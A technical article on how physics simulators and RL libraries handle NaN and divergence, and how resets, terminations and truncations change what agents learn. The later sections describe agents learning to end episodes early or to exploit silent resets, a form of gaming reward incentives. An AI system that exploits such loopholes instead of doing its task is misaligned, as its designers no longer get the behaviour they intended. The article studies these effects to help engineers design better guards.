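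Gymnasium then assembles its return values. The observation has 17 numbers: the torso's height and tilt, six joint angles, and nine velocities. The height is 6 mm below its reference value, the downward speed is 0.29 m/s, and everything else is zero. A normal episode also starts with the robot close to this pose and beginning to fall, so the agent has seen very similar observations thousands of times.

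The observation omits the horizontal position by default, because a good way of running should not depend on how far the robot has already run. The agent therefore has no direct sign that it is back at the starting point. The jump does affect the reward, because the task calculates speed from the change in horizontal position over the control step. The position also drops from 12 m to 0 in the dictionary of extra information, but learning algorithms normally ignore that dictionary.

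The termination signal is false, as it always is in HalfCheetah. The truncation signal is also false, unless this is the thousandth control step. Gymnasium counts control steps in a separate wrapper, so the episode doesn't get longer when the engine's clock returns to zero. On the next control step, the agent's commands work normally again.

The same reset in Ant or Hopper would also leave the episode running, because the state at the end of the control step passes their health tests. After the reset, the robot would move passively for only a few hundredths of a second, which is too short for it to leave its permitted range.

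### From a crash to a silent reset

Gym's v2 and v3 MuJoCo tasks ran on mujoco-py. In 2022 Gym added v4 versions that use MuJoCo's official Python bindings, and Gymnasium continued with those. With either set of bindings, the physics engine resets after a failed check. In HalfCheetah-v3, mujoco-py turned the warning into an exception that would normally stop the run. In HalfCheetah-v4, the same warning is printed to the console and `step` returns normally.

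For these tasks, the move to the official bindings turned a crash into a silent reset. The bindings raise Python exceptions for MuJoCo's fatal errors but not for its warnings, and the v4 code did not replace mujoco-py's warning handler. We can't tell from the code how often the tasks actually diverge, and a well-tuned model such as Hopper may almost never do so.

After the change, a completed run is no longer evidence of stable physics. If a v3 run finished and no code caught exceptions or ignored warnings, MuJoCo had raised no warning during the run. A v4 run can finish after any number of resets. A researcher who trains the same algorithm on both versions might even think v4 is more reliable, only because failures no longer stop the program.

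A run may use hundreds of environments for several days, and few people want to lose it to one divergence. But a program can keep running after a divergence without hiding it. Composer, for example, has an option to end the episode.

### Recovery in the training library

A training library can also handle the failure if the environment reports it. RLlib, the reinforcement-learning library in Ray, provides an exception that an environment's `step` function can raise when the environment fails occasionally. The RLlib component that runs the environment catches the exception and resets the environment. The documentation suggests this for unstable external simulators that the user can do little about. It also warns that an environment could keep failing and resetting in an infinite loop.

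With this design, the run continues and the learner receives no transition from the failed control step, so the agent gets no reward from the bad state and no penalty for causing it. RLlib also leaves this exception out of its error log. This avoids clutter, but the environment has to count failures itself.

A dm_control user could catch `PhysicsError` and raise RLlib's exception in its place. Gymnasium's MuJoCo tasks raise no such exception, so the environment's author would first have to read the warning counts after each control step, because RLlib cannot distinguish a silent reset from normal behaviour.

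| Layer | Signal it uses | What the learner receives after an engine reset |
|---|---|---|
| mujoco-py, default | Warning message | Nothing; an exception normally stops the run |
| mujoco-py, warnings ignored | None | Ordinary observation and reward; episode continues |
| dm_control, default | Rise in a warning count | Nothing; `PhysicsError` normally stops the run |
| dm_control, errors suppressed | Rise in a warning count | Ordinary observation and reward; episode continues, with a log entry for the first failure |
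| dm_control Composer, exceptions off | Rise in a warning count | Reward 0 and termination |
| Gymnasium MuJoCo tasks | None | Ordinary observation and reward; episode normally continues |
| RLlib | Exception from the environment | No transition for the failed control step; environment reset |

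## NaN handling in GPU simulators

The Python layers in the previous section manage one simulation per environment, so they can stop it or end its episode without affecting the others. A GPU simulator advances thousands of copies of a scene (worlds) in a single call, so its guards must handle one failed world while the rest are producing good data.

NVIDIA's Isaac Gym is an early GPU simulator for reinforcement learning. *Isaac Gym* (Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak et al., 2021) explains that older pipelines copied the physics state to the CPU after every step, computed observations and rewards there, and copied the results back to the GPU for the neural network. Isaac Gym keeps all of this on the GPU, which can hold tens of thousands of worlds, and trains 100 to 1,000 times faster than a conventional setup. But because the CPU no longer receives the state after each step, ordinary Python code can't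 check it for NaNs without added overhead.

### One failed world among thousands

A GPU runs a small program, called a kernel, in thousands of threads at once. A thread that finds a NaN can't raise a Python exception, because Python runs on the CPU and may already be queuing later work. The thread can only write a flag to GPU memory for other code to read.

MuJoCo Warp, a version of MuJoCo that Google DeepMind and NVIDIA develop for GPUs, stores a numeric flag for each world that shows whether the world has exceeded the memory reserved for contacts and other data. MuJoCo's developers warn that printing a message from a kernel makes threads wait for each other, which can slow training severely if many worlds fail. Reading the flags from Python is also slow, because the CPU has to wait for the GPU and copy the array. The developers recommend reading them only occasionally, for example at an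 environment reset, or testing them on the GPU. These flags report full buffers, but a flag for NaNs would cause the same delays.

Large batches also make rare failures common. If each world diverges once in 10 million control steps on average, a batch of 4,096 worlds will have a failure about every 2,400 control steps. If the learner updates its network every 24 control steps, that is about one failure per 100 updates, and a full training run may have thousands of updates. Stopping the batch each time would discard the work of 4,095 healthy worlds.

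Code that resets only the failed world has to avoid branching, because GPUs are slow when threads follow different branches of a program. MuJoCo's documentation for MJX, a version of MuJoCo for the numerical library JAX, shows the usual solution. The program prepares a fresh state for every world, then uses `data.where(done, reset_data)` to select the fresh state for worlds that have finished their episode and the old state for the rest. Multiplying the old state by 0 in finished worlds and by 1 elsewhere would not remove NaNs, because 0 × NaN is NaN.

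Parallel worlds in GPU simulators are not fully separate. Isaac Gym puts them all in one physics scene and filters out contacts between them. In MuJoCo Warp, they share a contact buffer, so a world with too many contacts can use space meant for others. If a failing world fills the buffer, healthy worlds may lose contacts and behave unpredictably, even though their own states contain no NaN.

### From a NaN joint speed to a failed run

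Many of these runs use proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that collects a short stretch of experience from every world and then updates the policy network on it. For each action, the network outputs a mean μ, and the algorithm samples the action from a normal distribution with that mean and a standard deviation σ. The σ produces the random variation that lets the agent explore. If a joint speed in one world becomes NaN, the following happens:

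1. The environment copies the speed into that world's row of the observation array. The other rows are normal.
2. The NaN spreads through the network's weighted sums, so every μ in the row is NaN. The network processes each row separately, so the other worlds still get ordinary actions.
3. PyTorch, the library that runs the network, checks σ before sampling. A NaN fails the test "σ is at least 0", and the program stops with the error "normal expects all elements of std >= 0.0".

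Step 3 may seem odd, because the NaN was in μ. In many PPO implementations, σ is a set of learned numbers shared by every world. But earlier versions of rsl_rl, a popular training library for robots, expanded σ to the shape of μ by calculating 0 × μ + σ, which turned a NaN in μ into a NaN in σ.

The bug report *actor's std becomes "nan" during PPO training*, by mitsuki-morita, fits this explanation. The run used 3,600 worlds in Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's successor to Isaac Gym, and crashed after the user added physics randomization. The printed standard deviations (σ) had 17 columns, one for each action. Row 1111 was NaN in every column, while the other rows shown had ordinary values and were identical to one another.

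The crash happened during the network update. PPO implementations usually shuffle the samples before an update, so row 1111 probably did not belong to world 1111. The network must already have processed these observations when it chose the actions. An observation may have been huge but finite and overflowed only after the update had changed some weights, but the report does not confirm this.

The same error can have a cause unrelated to physics. If σ is learned directly, a training update can make it negative. In *Unitree Go2 Training Script Error on Rough Env*, an Isaac Lab discussion, one user switched to learning the logarithm of σ, which should rule out negative values because an exponential is never negative. Another user still got the error with the logarithm. The likely cause is a NaN, rather than σ becoming too small as that user suspected, because zero passes PyTorch's test. A third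 user suggested looking for NaNs in custom rewards or observations.

In some setups, PyTorch instead rejects μ itself with the message "Expected parameter loc", as in *Isaac Gym error during training quadruped robot*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. A reply in *Modified FrankaCabinet Example with Actor's RigidBody set to nan* says this kind of error generally means the policy has received NaNs from the observations or rewards.

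### How a NaN spreads to other worlds

A crash during sampling at least protects the network. The damage is worse when a NaN enters a calculation that combines all the worlds.

Observation normalization is one such calculation. Many training programs keep a running mean and standard deviation for each observation, then subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation so that all the network's inputs have a similar scale. The mean over N worlds is

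m = (o₁ + o₂ + … + o_N) / N

If an observation is NaN in one world, the running mean of that observation across all worlds also becomes NaN. The program then subtracts this mean from the observation in every world, so the whole batch becomes NaN. The mean stays NaN even after the failed world resets, because each new mean includes the previous one.

A NaN can spread through rewards in the same way. PPO computes an advantage for each action, which measures how much better the action turned out than expected. It computes advantages backwards through the episode, so a NaN reward also affects those of earlier actions. Many implementations then normalize advantages over the whole batch, so one NaN makes all of them NaN.

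Even without normalization, the network update combines samples, because the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is an average over a minibatch. The crash with the "loc" message involved an array of 24,576 rows, which is the minibatch size for 4,096 worlds, 24 control steps and four minibatches. One NaN among those losses makes the average NaN. Training code then usually limits the size of the gradient by dividing by its length, which is also NaN, so a single update makes every weight in the network NaN. Resetting worlds no longer helps then, and the researcher has to go back to a saved copy of the network.

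A correct termination signal does not necessarily prevent this. The target for the last step of an episode often has the form

r + γ × (1 − d) × V

where r is the reward, V is the estimated value of the next state, and d is 1 after a termination. The factor (1 − d) is meant to remove V, but if V is NaN, the product is 0 × NaN, which is NaN. The environment therefore has to reset the failed world before it computes the next observation.

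Checking only the environment for NaNs is not always enough. In *Trying to port Jetbot RL RuntimeError*, a user added NaN checks to the observation, action and episode-end functions but still often got the error about σ. Those checks could miss a NaN reward or a σ that training had pushed below zero.

### What PhysX reports

Isaac Gym runs on PhysX, NVIDIA's physics engine, and so does Isaac Lab by default. When a body's state becomes invalid, PhysX-based simulators can print the warning "Invalid PhysX transform detected", followed by the body's name. A transform is a body's position and rotation. They can also print the error "Illegal BroadPhaseUpdateData". The broad phase is a quick search for pairs of bodies that might touch, and it can't place a body whose position is infinite or NaN.

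The forum thread *Illegal BroadPhaseUpdateData* (2023) shows how little these messages can reveal about the cause. A user was training a wheeled robot with PPO, and the simulation paused for about five minutes during each network update. The errors appeared when it resumed, so the user asked how to stop long pauses from triggering them. Later warnings listed seven parts of the robot, including the chassis and wheels, but the user could find no strange values in the model.

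The cause was the policy. After the first round of learning, its actions had grown from the range −1 to 1 to a range of −100,000 to 100,000. The wheels spun so fast that the robot travelled too far from the origin. PhysX uses single precision, so positions become less precise with distance. At 100 km from the origin, neighbouring representable positions are about 8 mm apart, which is too coarse for contacts between wheels and a floor.

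Clipping the actions would have prevented this failure. PPO samples actions from an unbounded normal distribution, so the environment has to clip them to the range it expects. However, clipping does not remove a NaN, which is also true in MuJoCo.

Jack, in *Training/simulation crashing, possibly due to NaN values*, describes a less obvious symptom that appeared while training drones in Isaac Lab, with rotor forces already limited. PhysX reported that it needed more memory for pairs of nearby objects and requested a capacity of −1,423,966,208. This negative value would result from storing about 2.87 billion in a signed 32-bit integer. Invalid positions could produce such a large number if the broad phase treated almost every pair of objects as close together, though the crash report does not confirm this.

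### Invalid bodies in Isaac Gym

Isaac Gym does not automatically repair a body whose state becomes NaN. A user of NVIDIA's forum, mihai.anca13, simulated a robot arm with a table and a mug. After a seemingly random number of steps, the mug's position, orientation and velocity all became NaN, and they stayed that way until the user's own reset function ran. In one failed episode, the arm had not touched the mug. Replaying the same actions did not reproduce the failure.

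Someone suggested in a reply that the random starting positions sometimes made objects overlap. The user tested this by deliberately placing objects inside each other. The objects flew apart, but none of their values became NaN. A simulation can therefore become violently unstable while all its values stay finite, and a NaN check would miss it.

Resetting an environment can also produce NaNs. In *Isaacgym preview 4 actor root state returns nans with isaacgymenvs-style task*, a user dropped a cylinder onto a plane. It fell and came to rest normally, but then its position and velocity became NaN, and the program later crashed inside the neural network. A respondent traced the problem to the task's setup code, which saved the starting state before Isaac Gym had filled in the values, so the saved state was all zeros, including the cylinder's orientation.

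Isaac Gym stores an orientation as a quaternion, four numbers whose squares must add up to 1. The saved starting state contained four zeros, which do not describe any orientation, and scaling them to length 1 divides zero by zero, which gives NaN. Each environment reset wrote these zeros back into the simulation, producing another NaN instead of removing the existing one. The fix was to request fresh values from the simulator before saving the starting state.

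The same task shows why a NaN can persist. The task was apparently meant to end an episode if the cylinder moved more than a set distance from the centre, but the next line of code overwrote that decision, so episodes ended only at the time limit of 500 control steps. Fixing this bug would not have removed the NaN any sooner, because testing whether a NaN position is greater than the set distance always returns false. The training configuration also normalized observations, values and advantages, so the NaN could spread to the other worlds in several ways.

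### Isaac Lab's termination tests

Isaac Lab provides ready-made functions that end episodes, and a task's author chooses which ones to use. In Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.terminations*, none of these functions tests explicitly for NaN. Their behaviour depends on how each comparison works:

| Function | Ends the episode if | Result for NaN |
|---|---|---|
| `time_out` | The episode reaches its time limit | Unaffected; ends at the limit |
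| `bad_orientation` | The robot leans more than a set angle | Continues |
| `root_height_below_minimum` | The robot's base is too low | Continues |
| `joint_pos_out_of_limit` | A joint is outside its range | Continues |
| `joint_vel_out_of_limit` | A joint moves too fast | Continues |
| `joint_effort_out_of_limit` | Requested and applied torque differ | Ends |
| `illegal_contact` | A contact force exceeds a threshold | Continues |

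The torque function ends the episode when a torque is NaN, but more or less by accident. It ends the episode if the torque the controller requested is not close to the torque the simulator applied, and PyTorch does not treat a NaN as close to anything, even another NaN. The function also ends the episode whenever a motor reaches its torque limit, so it is a poor general guard for robots that need full power.

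Infinity and very large finite values trigger the limits on joint position and speed, so a strict speed limit can end the episode before any NaN appears, like the one in Gymnasium's Hopper. The speed limit has no effect if the simulation diverges so fast that a joint goes from an ordinary speed to NaN within one control step.

A task author can cover this case by adding a test such as `~torch.isfinite(joint_vel).all(dim=1)`, which returns true for each world with a NaN or infinite joint velocity and runs on the GPU for all worlds at once. A complete guard would also test the robot's base and any loose objects. In mihai.anca13's scene, testing only the arm's joints would not have detected the invalid mug.

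### MuJoCo on the GPU

Tasks moved from ordinary MuJoCo to MuJoCo Warp, a GPU version, appear to lose the engine's automatic reset. MuJoCo's documentation lists the option to turn off this reset as unavailable in MuJoCo Warp. That could also mean the reset is always on, but mjlab's *FAQ & Troubleshooting* describes NaNs spreading from MuJoCo Warp's physics state to the policy network. In ordinary MuJoCo, the acceleration check would normally have replaced such a state before the integrator ran.

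MJX also lacks the reset. Its step function computes the accelerations and integrates them without the C version's validity checks. An MJX speed test can therefore finish and report its steps per second even if every position is NaN.

MuJoCo Warp lacks MuJoCo's limit of 10¹⁰. The unstable spring from the earlier sections exceeds this limit after 12 physics steps, when ordinary MuJoCo would reset it. In MuJoCo Warp, which uses single precision, the acceleration would keep growing until it overflowed at about the 60th step. If a control step covers four physics steps, the agent would receive 14 consecutive observations that are finite but meaningless.

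The reward can become infinite before the state does. Suppose the task penalizes the square of the speed. In single precision, the square overflows when the speed exceeds about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ m/s, which the spring reaches after 33 physics steps. The penalty is then infinite at the end of six consecutive control steps in which every position, velocity and acceleration is still finite. A guard that checks only the physics state would let those six rewards into the batch.

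MuJoCo's developers treat unexpected NaNs in MuJoCo Warp as possible bugs and ask users to report them. They attribute differences from ordinary MuJoCo to single precision, which can affect the contact solver, collision detection and small friction values. A model that is stable on the CPU may therefore need a shorter timestep or softer contacts on the GPU.

Without an engine reset, an invalid world stays invalid. NaNs are therefore easier to find than in ordinary MuJoCo, because a check at the end of a control step will still detect a NaN from the first physics step. The task then has to start the new episode itself. In MuJoCo Warp, it should also clear the stored acceleration from the previous step, because the contact solver always starts its search from that value. A reset that rewrites only positions and velocities could leave a NaN in that acceleration and corrupt the new episode.

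*MuJoCo Playground* (2025) introduces a collection of robot-learning tasks that run on MJX, including new versions of most tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite. These versions end the episode if any position or velocity is NaN. In the CPU originals, an instability normally raises a `PhysicsError` and stops the program instead. The NaN check does not detect infinite values, but an infinite position usually produces a NaN soon afterwards.

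Playground uses training code from Brax, an older Google project that combined a physics engine with learning algorithms. MJX has replaced Brax's general-purpose physics engine, which its developers no longer maintain, but researchers still use Brax's learning algorithms and wrappers. When a task reports the end of an episode, Brax's auto-reset wrapper selects a saved starting state for that world. A NaN in the old state does not carry over into the new episode because the wrapper selects the saved state instead of multiplying by a mask.

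### mjlab's nan_detection

mjlab runs on MuJoCo Warp and has a ready-made termination for invalid states, `nan_detection`. According to mjlab's *Terminations*, each termination function returns one true or false value per world, and `nan_detection` returns true if a NaN or infinity appears anywhere in that world's physics state. A manager combines the results of all the functions and tells the learner which worlds have finished.

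The guard is optional. The task's author enables it by adding an entry with a name and the function to the list of terminations. The example in mjlab's *NaN Guard* also sets `time_out=False`, so the episode ends in termination instead of truncation. Termination suits an invalid state better because no network can estimate a value from NaNs.

The order of operations within a control step determines whether the NaN reaches the network:

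1. MuJoCo Warp runs the physics steps.
2. mjlab evaluates the terminations and rewards.
3. It resets the worlds that have finished.
4. It recomputes derived quantities, such as the positions of the robot's limbs, and then the observations.

The policy therefore receives the first observation of the new episode instead of the NaN. However, mjlab computes the reward in stage 2 from the invalid state, so its reward code sets NaN and infinite reward terms to zero before adding them to the total.

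Replacing rewards this way keeps the batch valid, but it can distort the training signal. In the spring example, the penalty for speed grows enormous over several control steps, then drops to zero when it overflows, so the agent would receive a smaller penalty for an infinite speed than for a large one. PyTorch's general function, `nan_to_num`, also turns NaN into 0, but by default it turns infinity into the largest finite number. That reward would be valid, but it could overflow again when the learner squared it.

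mjlab logs each of these terminations as `Episode_Termination/nan_term`, where `nan_term` is the name from the configuration. A researcher can therefore see the failures next to the other training statistics, which MuJoCo's console warnings do not allow. mjlab's developers still call the guard a band-aid, since a policy cannot learn a task that always triggers it, and provide a separate recorder, `nan_guard`, for finding the cause.

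### Simulators and wrappers that stop

If its rigid-body solver finds NaN accelerations, Genesis, an open-source GPU simulator for robotics, raises a Python exception with advice to shorten the timestep. Unlike the error about σ, this identifies the physics as the source of the problem. But the exception interrupts every world, so a long run needs extra code to recover from it.

Training code can stop a run at the first NaN even if the simulator does not. Stable-Baselines3's `VecCheckNan` wrapper checks the values passing between the environments and the learner. With `raise_exception=True`, it stops the run at the first NaN or infinity and reports whether the value came from the environment or the model. The wrapper works with CPU arrays, so using it with a GPU simulator would require copying data from the GPU to the CPU, which these simulators avoid.

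A guard that stops at any NaN can be too strict, because some programs use NaN deliberately to mark a missing value. Isaac Lab and mjlab both lose an episode's final observation when they reset a world automatically. TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement-learning library, has an option that replaces the lost observation with NaNs. Every completed episode then produces NaNs, even if the physics was stable. A NaN check therefore has to run on the physics state or skip these entries.

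Newton, a newer GPU physics engine, offers several solvers. According to Newton's *MuJoCo Integration*, one of them runs on MuJoCo Warp, so users who choose it also need a task-level guard against NaNs. Isaac Lab's *Releases* describes a beta of version 3.0 that can run on either PhysX or Newton, so the same task may fail differently depending on the engine. PhysX may print the name of an invalid body, while MuJoCo Warp may give no message until the policy network fails. A termination test on the state itself works with both.

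### The four responses compared

| Response | Example | Failed world | Other worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | MuJoCo Warp without a task-level guard | Stays invalid until an environment reset | Continue until the NaN stops the program or corrupts the network |
| Replace the value | mjlab's reward code | Stays invalid, but its reward is finite | Continue |
| Terminate one world | `nan_detection`; Playground's Control Suite tasks | Starts a new episode | Continue |
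| Stop the run | Genesis; `VecCheckNan` | Stops | Stop |

For large-scale training, terminating one world is usually the best of these responses, provided that the reward for the last step is finite. Replacing NaN values without doing anything else is the riskiest. If the code changes every NaN in the observations to zero, the network receives a plausible robot state with all joints at angle zero and no movement. The physics state is still NaN, so the robot no longer responds to actions, and the learner trains on those observations until the episode reaches its time limit. Like a silent reset in ordinary MuJoCo, this gives no sign of a failure, but it lasts longer because the engine never returns to a valid state.

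Stopping the run makes more sense while a researcher is still developing a task, because a NaN at that stage often comes from a mistake, such as the all-zero orientation, that affects every world and that resetting can't fix. A run that stops at the first NaN exposes the mistake within seconds. With `nan_detection`, the same task would keep resetting every world without making progress.

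## How a reset changes what the agent learns

A guard affects learning through the reward, next observation and end-of-episode signal that it leaves in the training data for the failed control step. The learner uses these to compute a target, the number toward which it adjusts its estimate of how good the action was. The target determines whether the agent learns to avoid numerical failures, ignore them or seek them out.

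The targets below follow from the standard update rule. The experiments described with them are indirect tests, because they ended or reset episodes for falls, collisions, time limits and emergency stops, not for invalid numbers.

### A learning target for each response

For an ordinary action, the target is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, r + γV(next state). Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, drop the second term only where the environment itself ends the episode, as when a robot falls. Applying the same rule to guards gives:

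| Response | Learning target | With equal r, the agent prefers it to an ordinary action if |
|---|---|---|
| Silent reset | r + γV(default state) | V(default state) > V(next state) |
| Termination | r | V(next state) < 0 |
| Truncation | r + γV(last valid state) | V(last valid state) > V(next state) |
| Termination with penalty c | r − c | γV(next state) < −c |
| Discarded episode | None | No preference forms |

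The last column assumes that the failed step and the ordinary step earn the same reward. In general, the agent prefers triggering the guard whenever the guard's target is higher than the value of its best ordinary action. It can learn this preference only if it triggers the guard often enough to estimate the result.

With a silent reset, the learner uses the ordinary formula because nothing marks the end of the episode. *rl-triton* (2026), which describes GPU code for these calculations, warns against this mistake at truncations because the next value in the buffer belongs to the next episode and cannot be used to estimate future rewards in the old one. Software can avoid the mistake only if the end of the episode is marked.

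Truncation gives the agent little incentive to cause or avoid the failure. If the last valid state is the one in which the agent acted, the target exceeds the value of the best ordinary action only when r > (1 − γ)V. For a state with a value of 100 and γ = 0.99, the reward must exceed 1, which is the constant reward per step that would produce that value. The agent therefore learns to prefer the failure only if the failed step has an unusually high reward.

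### When ending the episode pays

Suppose an agent can receive +1 at every control step indefinitely. At γ = 0.99, its return is 1/(1 − γ) = 100. If an action triggers termination, the agent keeps the +1 for that step but loses the remaining 0.99 × 100 = 99. Now suppose the agent receives −1 at every step, as in many tasks that reward finishing quickly, and has no way to finish. Its return is −100, and termination raises it by 99 to −1. A termination penalty would have to exceed 99 to deter this agent, since a penalty of 10 would only lower the return from terminating to −11, which is still better than −100.

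*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves the same point for an idealized agent that knows its environment perfectly. Death is equivalent to receiving zero reward forever, so it is the worst outcome if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best if they lie between −1 and 0. If all rewards are negative and some action leads to certain death, the agent takes that action.

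Adding a constant to every reward can therefore change whether an agent seeks or avoids termination. With a silent reset, the constant doesn't affect how the default state compares with the ordinary next state, because it shifts both values by the same amount.

Learning agents do respond to this incentive. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, studied imitation learning, where a second network, the discriminator, rewards the agent for resembling an expert. They froze an untrained discriminator so that every action received the same positive reward, about 0.69. An agent trained on Hopper with this reward still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score. It had no demonstrations and no reward for moving forward, but its rewards stopped when it fell. Kostrikov and colleagues also report the opposite effect when a discriminator gives mostly negative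 rewards early in training. Agents then commonly learn to end their episodes sooner.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these effects survival bias and termination bias. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, includes a minimal test for them. In this test, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in one version and −1 in the other.

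The size of the incentive also affects what the agent learns. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, trained a two-legged walker with a bonus of 0, 1 or 5 for every timestep on which it had not fallen. With a bonus of 1 it learned to walk. With no bonus it tended to fall forward, and with a bonus of 5 it balanced without taking a step. With a bonus of 5 and their discount factor of 0.99, a fall forfeits about 500 in future bonuses, more than the walker could expect to gain by risking a step. A termination guard can make an agent overcautious in the same way if the behaviour the agent needs to learn sometimes triggers the guard.

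Termination can dominate training even when the guard adds no penalty. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) fine-tuned a policy for landing a simulated spacecraft while an automated supervisor could trigger an emergency stop. In one test they set the added reward to zero everywhere, so the policy should not have changed. Because they marked each stop as a termination, the policy learned to avoid stops anyway, and its success rate fell sharply. They remedied this by treating each stop as a truncation, which changes the target from −e to −e + γV(next state), where e is 1 if a stop occurred and 0 otherwise.

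### Whether a numerical failure is a termination or a truncation

That extra γV can matter a lot. Pardo and colleagues trained PPO agents in short episodes, treating each time limit as either a termination or a truncation. Truncation worked much better on tasks meant to continue indefinitely. One Hopper agent trained only on 200-step episodes could hop for at least a million steps. Reda and colleagues also found large gains from truncation with another algorithm, TD3, especially for Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the time limit more often.

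Pardo and colleagues argue that an episode should be treated as truncated whenever something other than the environment ends it early. By that standard, a numerical failure should be a truncation, because a real robot's joint angle never becomes NaN. *Gymnasium* (2024), which introduces the environment library, however, defines termination by the state reached and truncation by time, so a NaN state fits its definition of termination.

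The choice should depend on what the researcher wants the agent to learn. Truncation suits a rare artefact that has little to do with the task, because it leaves the agent's preferences almost unchanged. The environment must then supply the last valid observation instead of the NaNs, and that observation must also be plausible. If the robot is already moving at a million metres per second, the network's estimate is unreliable because the network wasn't trained on similar states.

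Termination is better if the agent should avoid unstable states, but only if rewards are mostly positive. A more general method is to set the final reward to r_min/(1 − γ), where r_min is the lowest ordinary reward. With a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.99, the final reward is −100. The agent then never gets a higher return by ending the episode than by continuing, even if it has no prospect of finishing the task.

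Rare failures that the agent cannot predict have little effect under either rule. If each control step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of termination, the value of earning +1 per step falls from 100 to 91. At the previous section's example rate of 1 in 10 million, it falls by only 0.001. Guards mainly change a policy when failures depend on what the agent does.

### When a silent reset rescues the agent

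A robot can get stuck in a position, such as lying on its back. Suppose this stuck state has a value of 20, the default state has a value of 90, and the discount factor is 0.99. A silent reset to the default state is then worth 0.99 × 90 = 89.1 plus the reward on the failed step, while carrying on is worth 20. If that reward is zero, the agent gains 69.1 from the reset.

The table applies the learning targets to this robot and to the two agents from the survival example. It assumes that the last two have the same value in every state, and uses a penalty of 10:

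| Action | Stuck robot, r = 0 on the failed step | +1 at every step | −1 at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary action | 20 | 100 | −100 |
| Silent reset | **89.1** | 100 | −100 |
| Termination | 0 | 1 | **−1** |
| Truncation | 19.8 | 100 | −100 |
| Termination with penalty | −10 | −9 | −11 |

For the stuck robot, only the silent reset is better than continuing. Termination also moves the robot to a fresh starting state, but the reward earned in the new episode does not count toward the action that ended the old one.

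The closest measured counterpart comes from Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*. They modified five MuJoCo tasks so that a robot that fell or flipped over returned to a starting state at a cost of 10, while the learner continued to count rewards after the reset. The target is r − 10 + γV(starting state), which is the silent-reset target with a penalty. They compared these agents with others that counted rewards only up to the reset, as after a termination. The results for SAC, one of the four algorithms tested, cover 10,000 steps with the final policies:

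| Task | Resets, counting later rewards | Resets, counting rewards only up to the reset | Average reward per step, respectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 163.5 | 1.4 | 8.01 and 6.16 |
| Walker2d | 91.1 | 23.9 | 5.79 and 5.01 |
| Hopper | 52.3 | 11.0 | 4.20 and 3.96 |
| Ant | 2.6 | 1.1 | 7.22 and 4.75 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.3 | 6.7 | 13.07 and 8.57 |

The Humanoid result matches the arithmetic. At a reward of about 8 per step and a discount of 0.99, the robot's discounted future reward is about 800. The agent loses nearly all of that at a termination but only 10 at a reset, so with resets it can run recklessly and fall every 60 steps or so without losing much. The HalfCheetah result shows that a small loss per reset does not always lead to more resets, perhaps because a reset seldom helps a robot that can run without flipping over.

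A larger penalty for resetting often reduces resets, but not reliably. When Wan and colleagues raised the penalty from 1 to 100, SAC's resets on Humanoid fell from 215 to 2, with almost no change in reward (excluding the penalty). But on Walker2d, SAC's resets rose from an average of 76 to 198, although the counts varied widely between runs.

Resets can also help an agent that does not choose them. Wan and colleagues added a small chance of a reset at each step to tasks that had no resets. In a task where a humanoid has to stand up, an agent trained without resets stayed near one poor posture for long periods. Random resets moved it out of that posture and tripled SAC's improvement over a random policy. The benefit depends on the task. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) found no benefit in a version of MountainCar, a simple driving task,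 where the agent could easily find the goal unaided. In a harder version with a reward of −1 per step, frequent resets made learning slightly worse.

Silent resets can give an agent an incentive to trigger them, but the agent may not learn how. Wan and colleagues gave agents an extra output that set the probability of a reset. These agents did about as well as agents with fixed reset rules in many tasks and better in a few, but on Humanoid all four algorithms did much worse. Learning to trigger a reset through numerical instability is probably harder, because the agent has to discover a sequence of motor commands that makes the physics diverge.

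### HalfCheetah's position reward

In tasks that reward movement, a silent reset can make the reward on the failed step enormous. Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah* defines the forward reward as the change in horizontal position over the control step, divided by 0.05 s. The control cost is at most 0.6, small enough to ignore here.

If the robot is 40 m ahead of its starting point when the engine resets, the environment computes a reward of (0 − 40)/0.05 = −800. If it is 40 m behind, the reward is (0 + 40)/0.05 = +800. A good runner at 10 m/s receives about 10 per step, so a single reset can cancel the reward from 80 steps of good running or add the same amount.

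Without discounting, these rewards telescope, meaning that all the intermediate positions cancel:

(x₁ − x₀)/0.05 + (x₂ − x₁)/0.05 + … + (x_T − x_{T−1})/0.05 = (x_T − x₀)/0.05

The total depends only on the final position x_T and the starting position x₀. Suppose the robot runs 40 m, suffers a silent reset and then runs another 30 m:

| Stage | Change in position | Sum of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First run | +40 m | +800 |
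| Silent reset | −40 m | −800 |
| Second run | +30 m | +600 |
| Total | +30 m | +600 |

The robot ran 70 m, which should have earned a reward of 1,400, but it loses the reward for all the distance it had covered before the reset. The loss grows with that distance, so a reset at 1 m takes away only 20. If the robot has run backwards, the +800 just cancels the reward it lost by doing so.

This changes how much a stuck agent gains from a reset. With the values of 20 and 90 used above, a HalfCheetah stuck on its back gains 69.1 from a reset, not counting the reward for the jump back to the start. The jump reduces the reward by 20 for each metre the agent is ahead of the start, so the reset is beneficial only if the agent is less than about 3.5 m ahead. If the agent is behind the start, the jump adds to the gain.

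Learning algorithms discount later rewards, so the refund is worth less than the original loss. Running backwards at 2 m/s to reach −40 m takes 400 control steps. Discounted to the start, the penalties total about 196, while the +800 refund at the end is worth only about 14. An agent therefore has no reason to run backwards to collect the refund, but one that is already far behind has a strong reason to reset.

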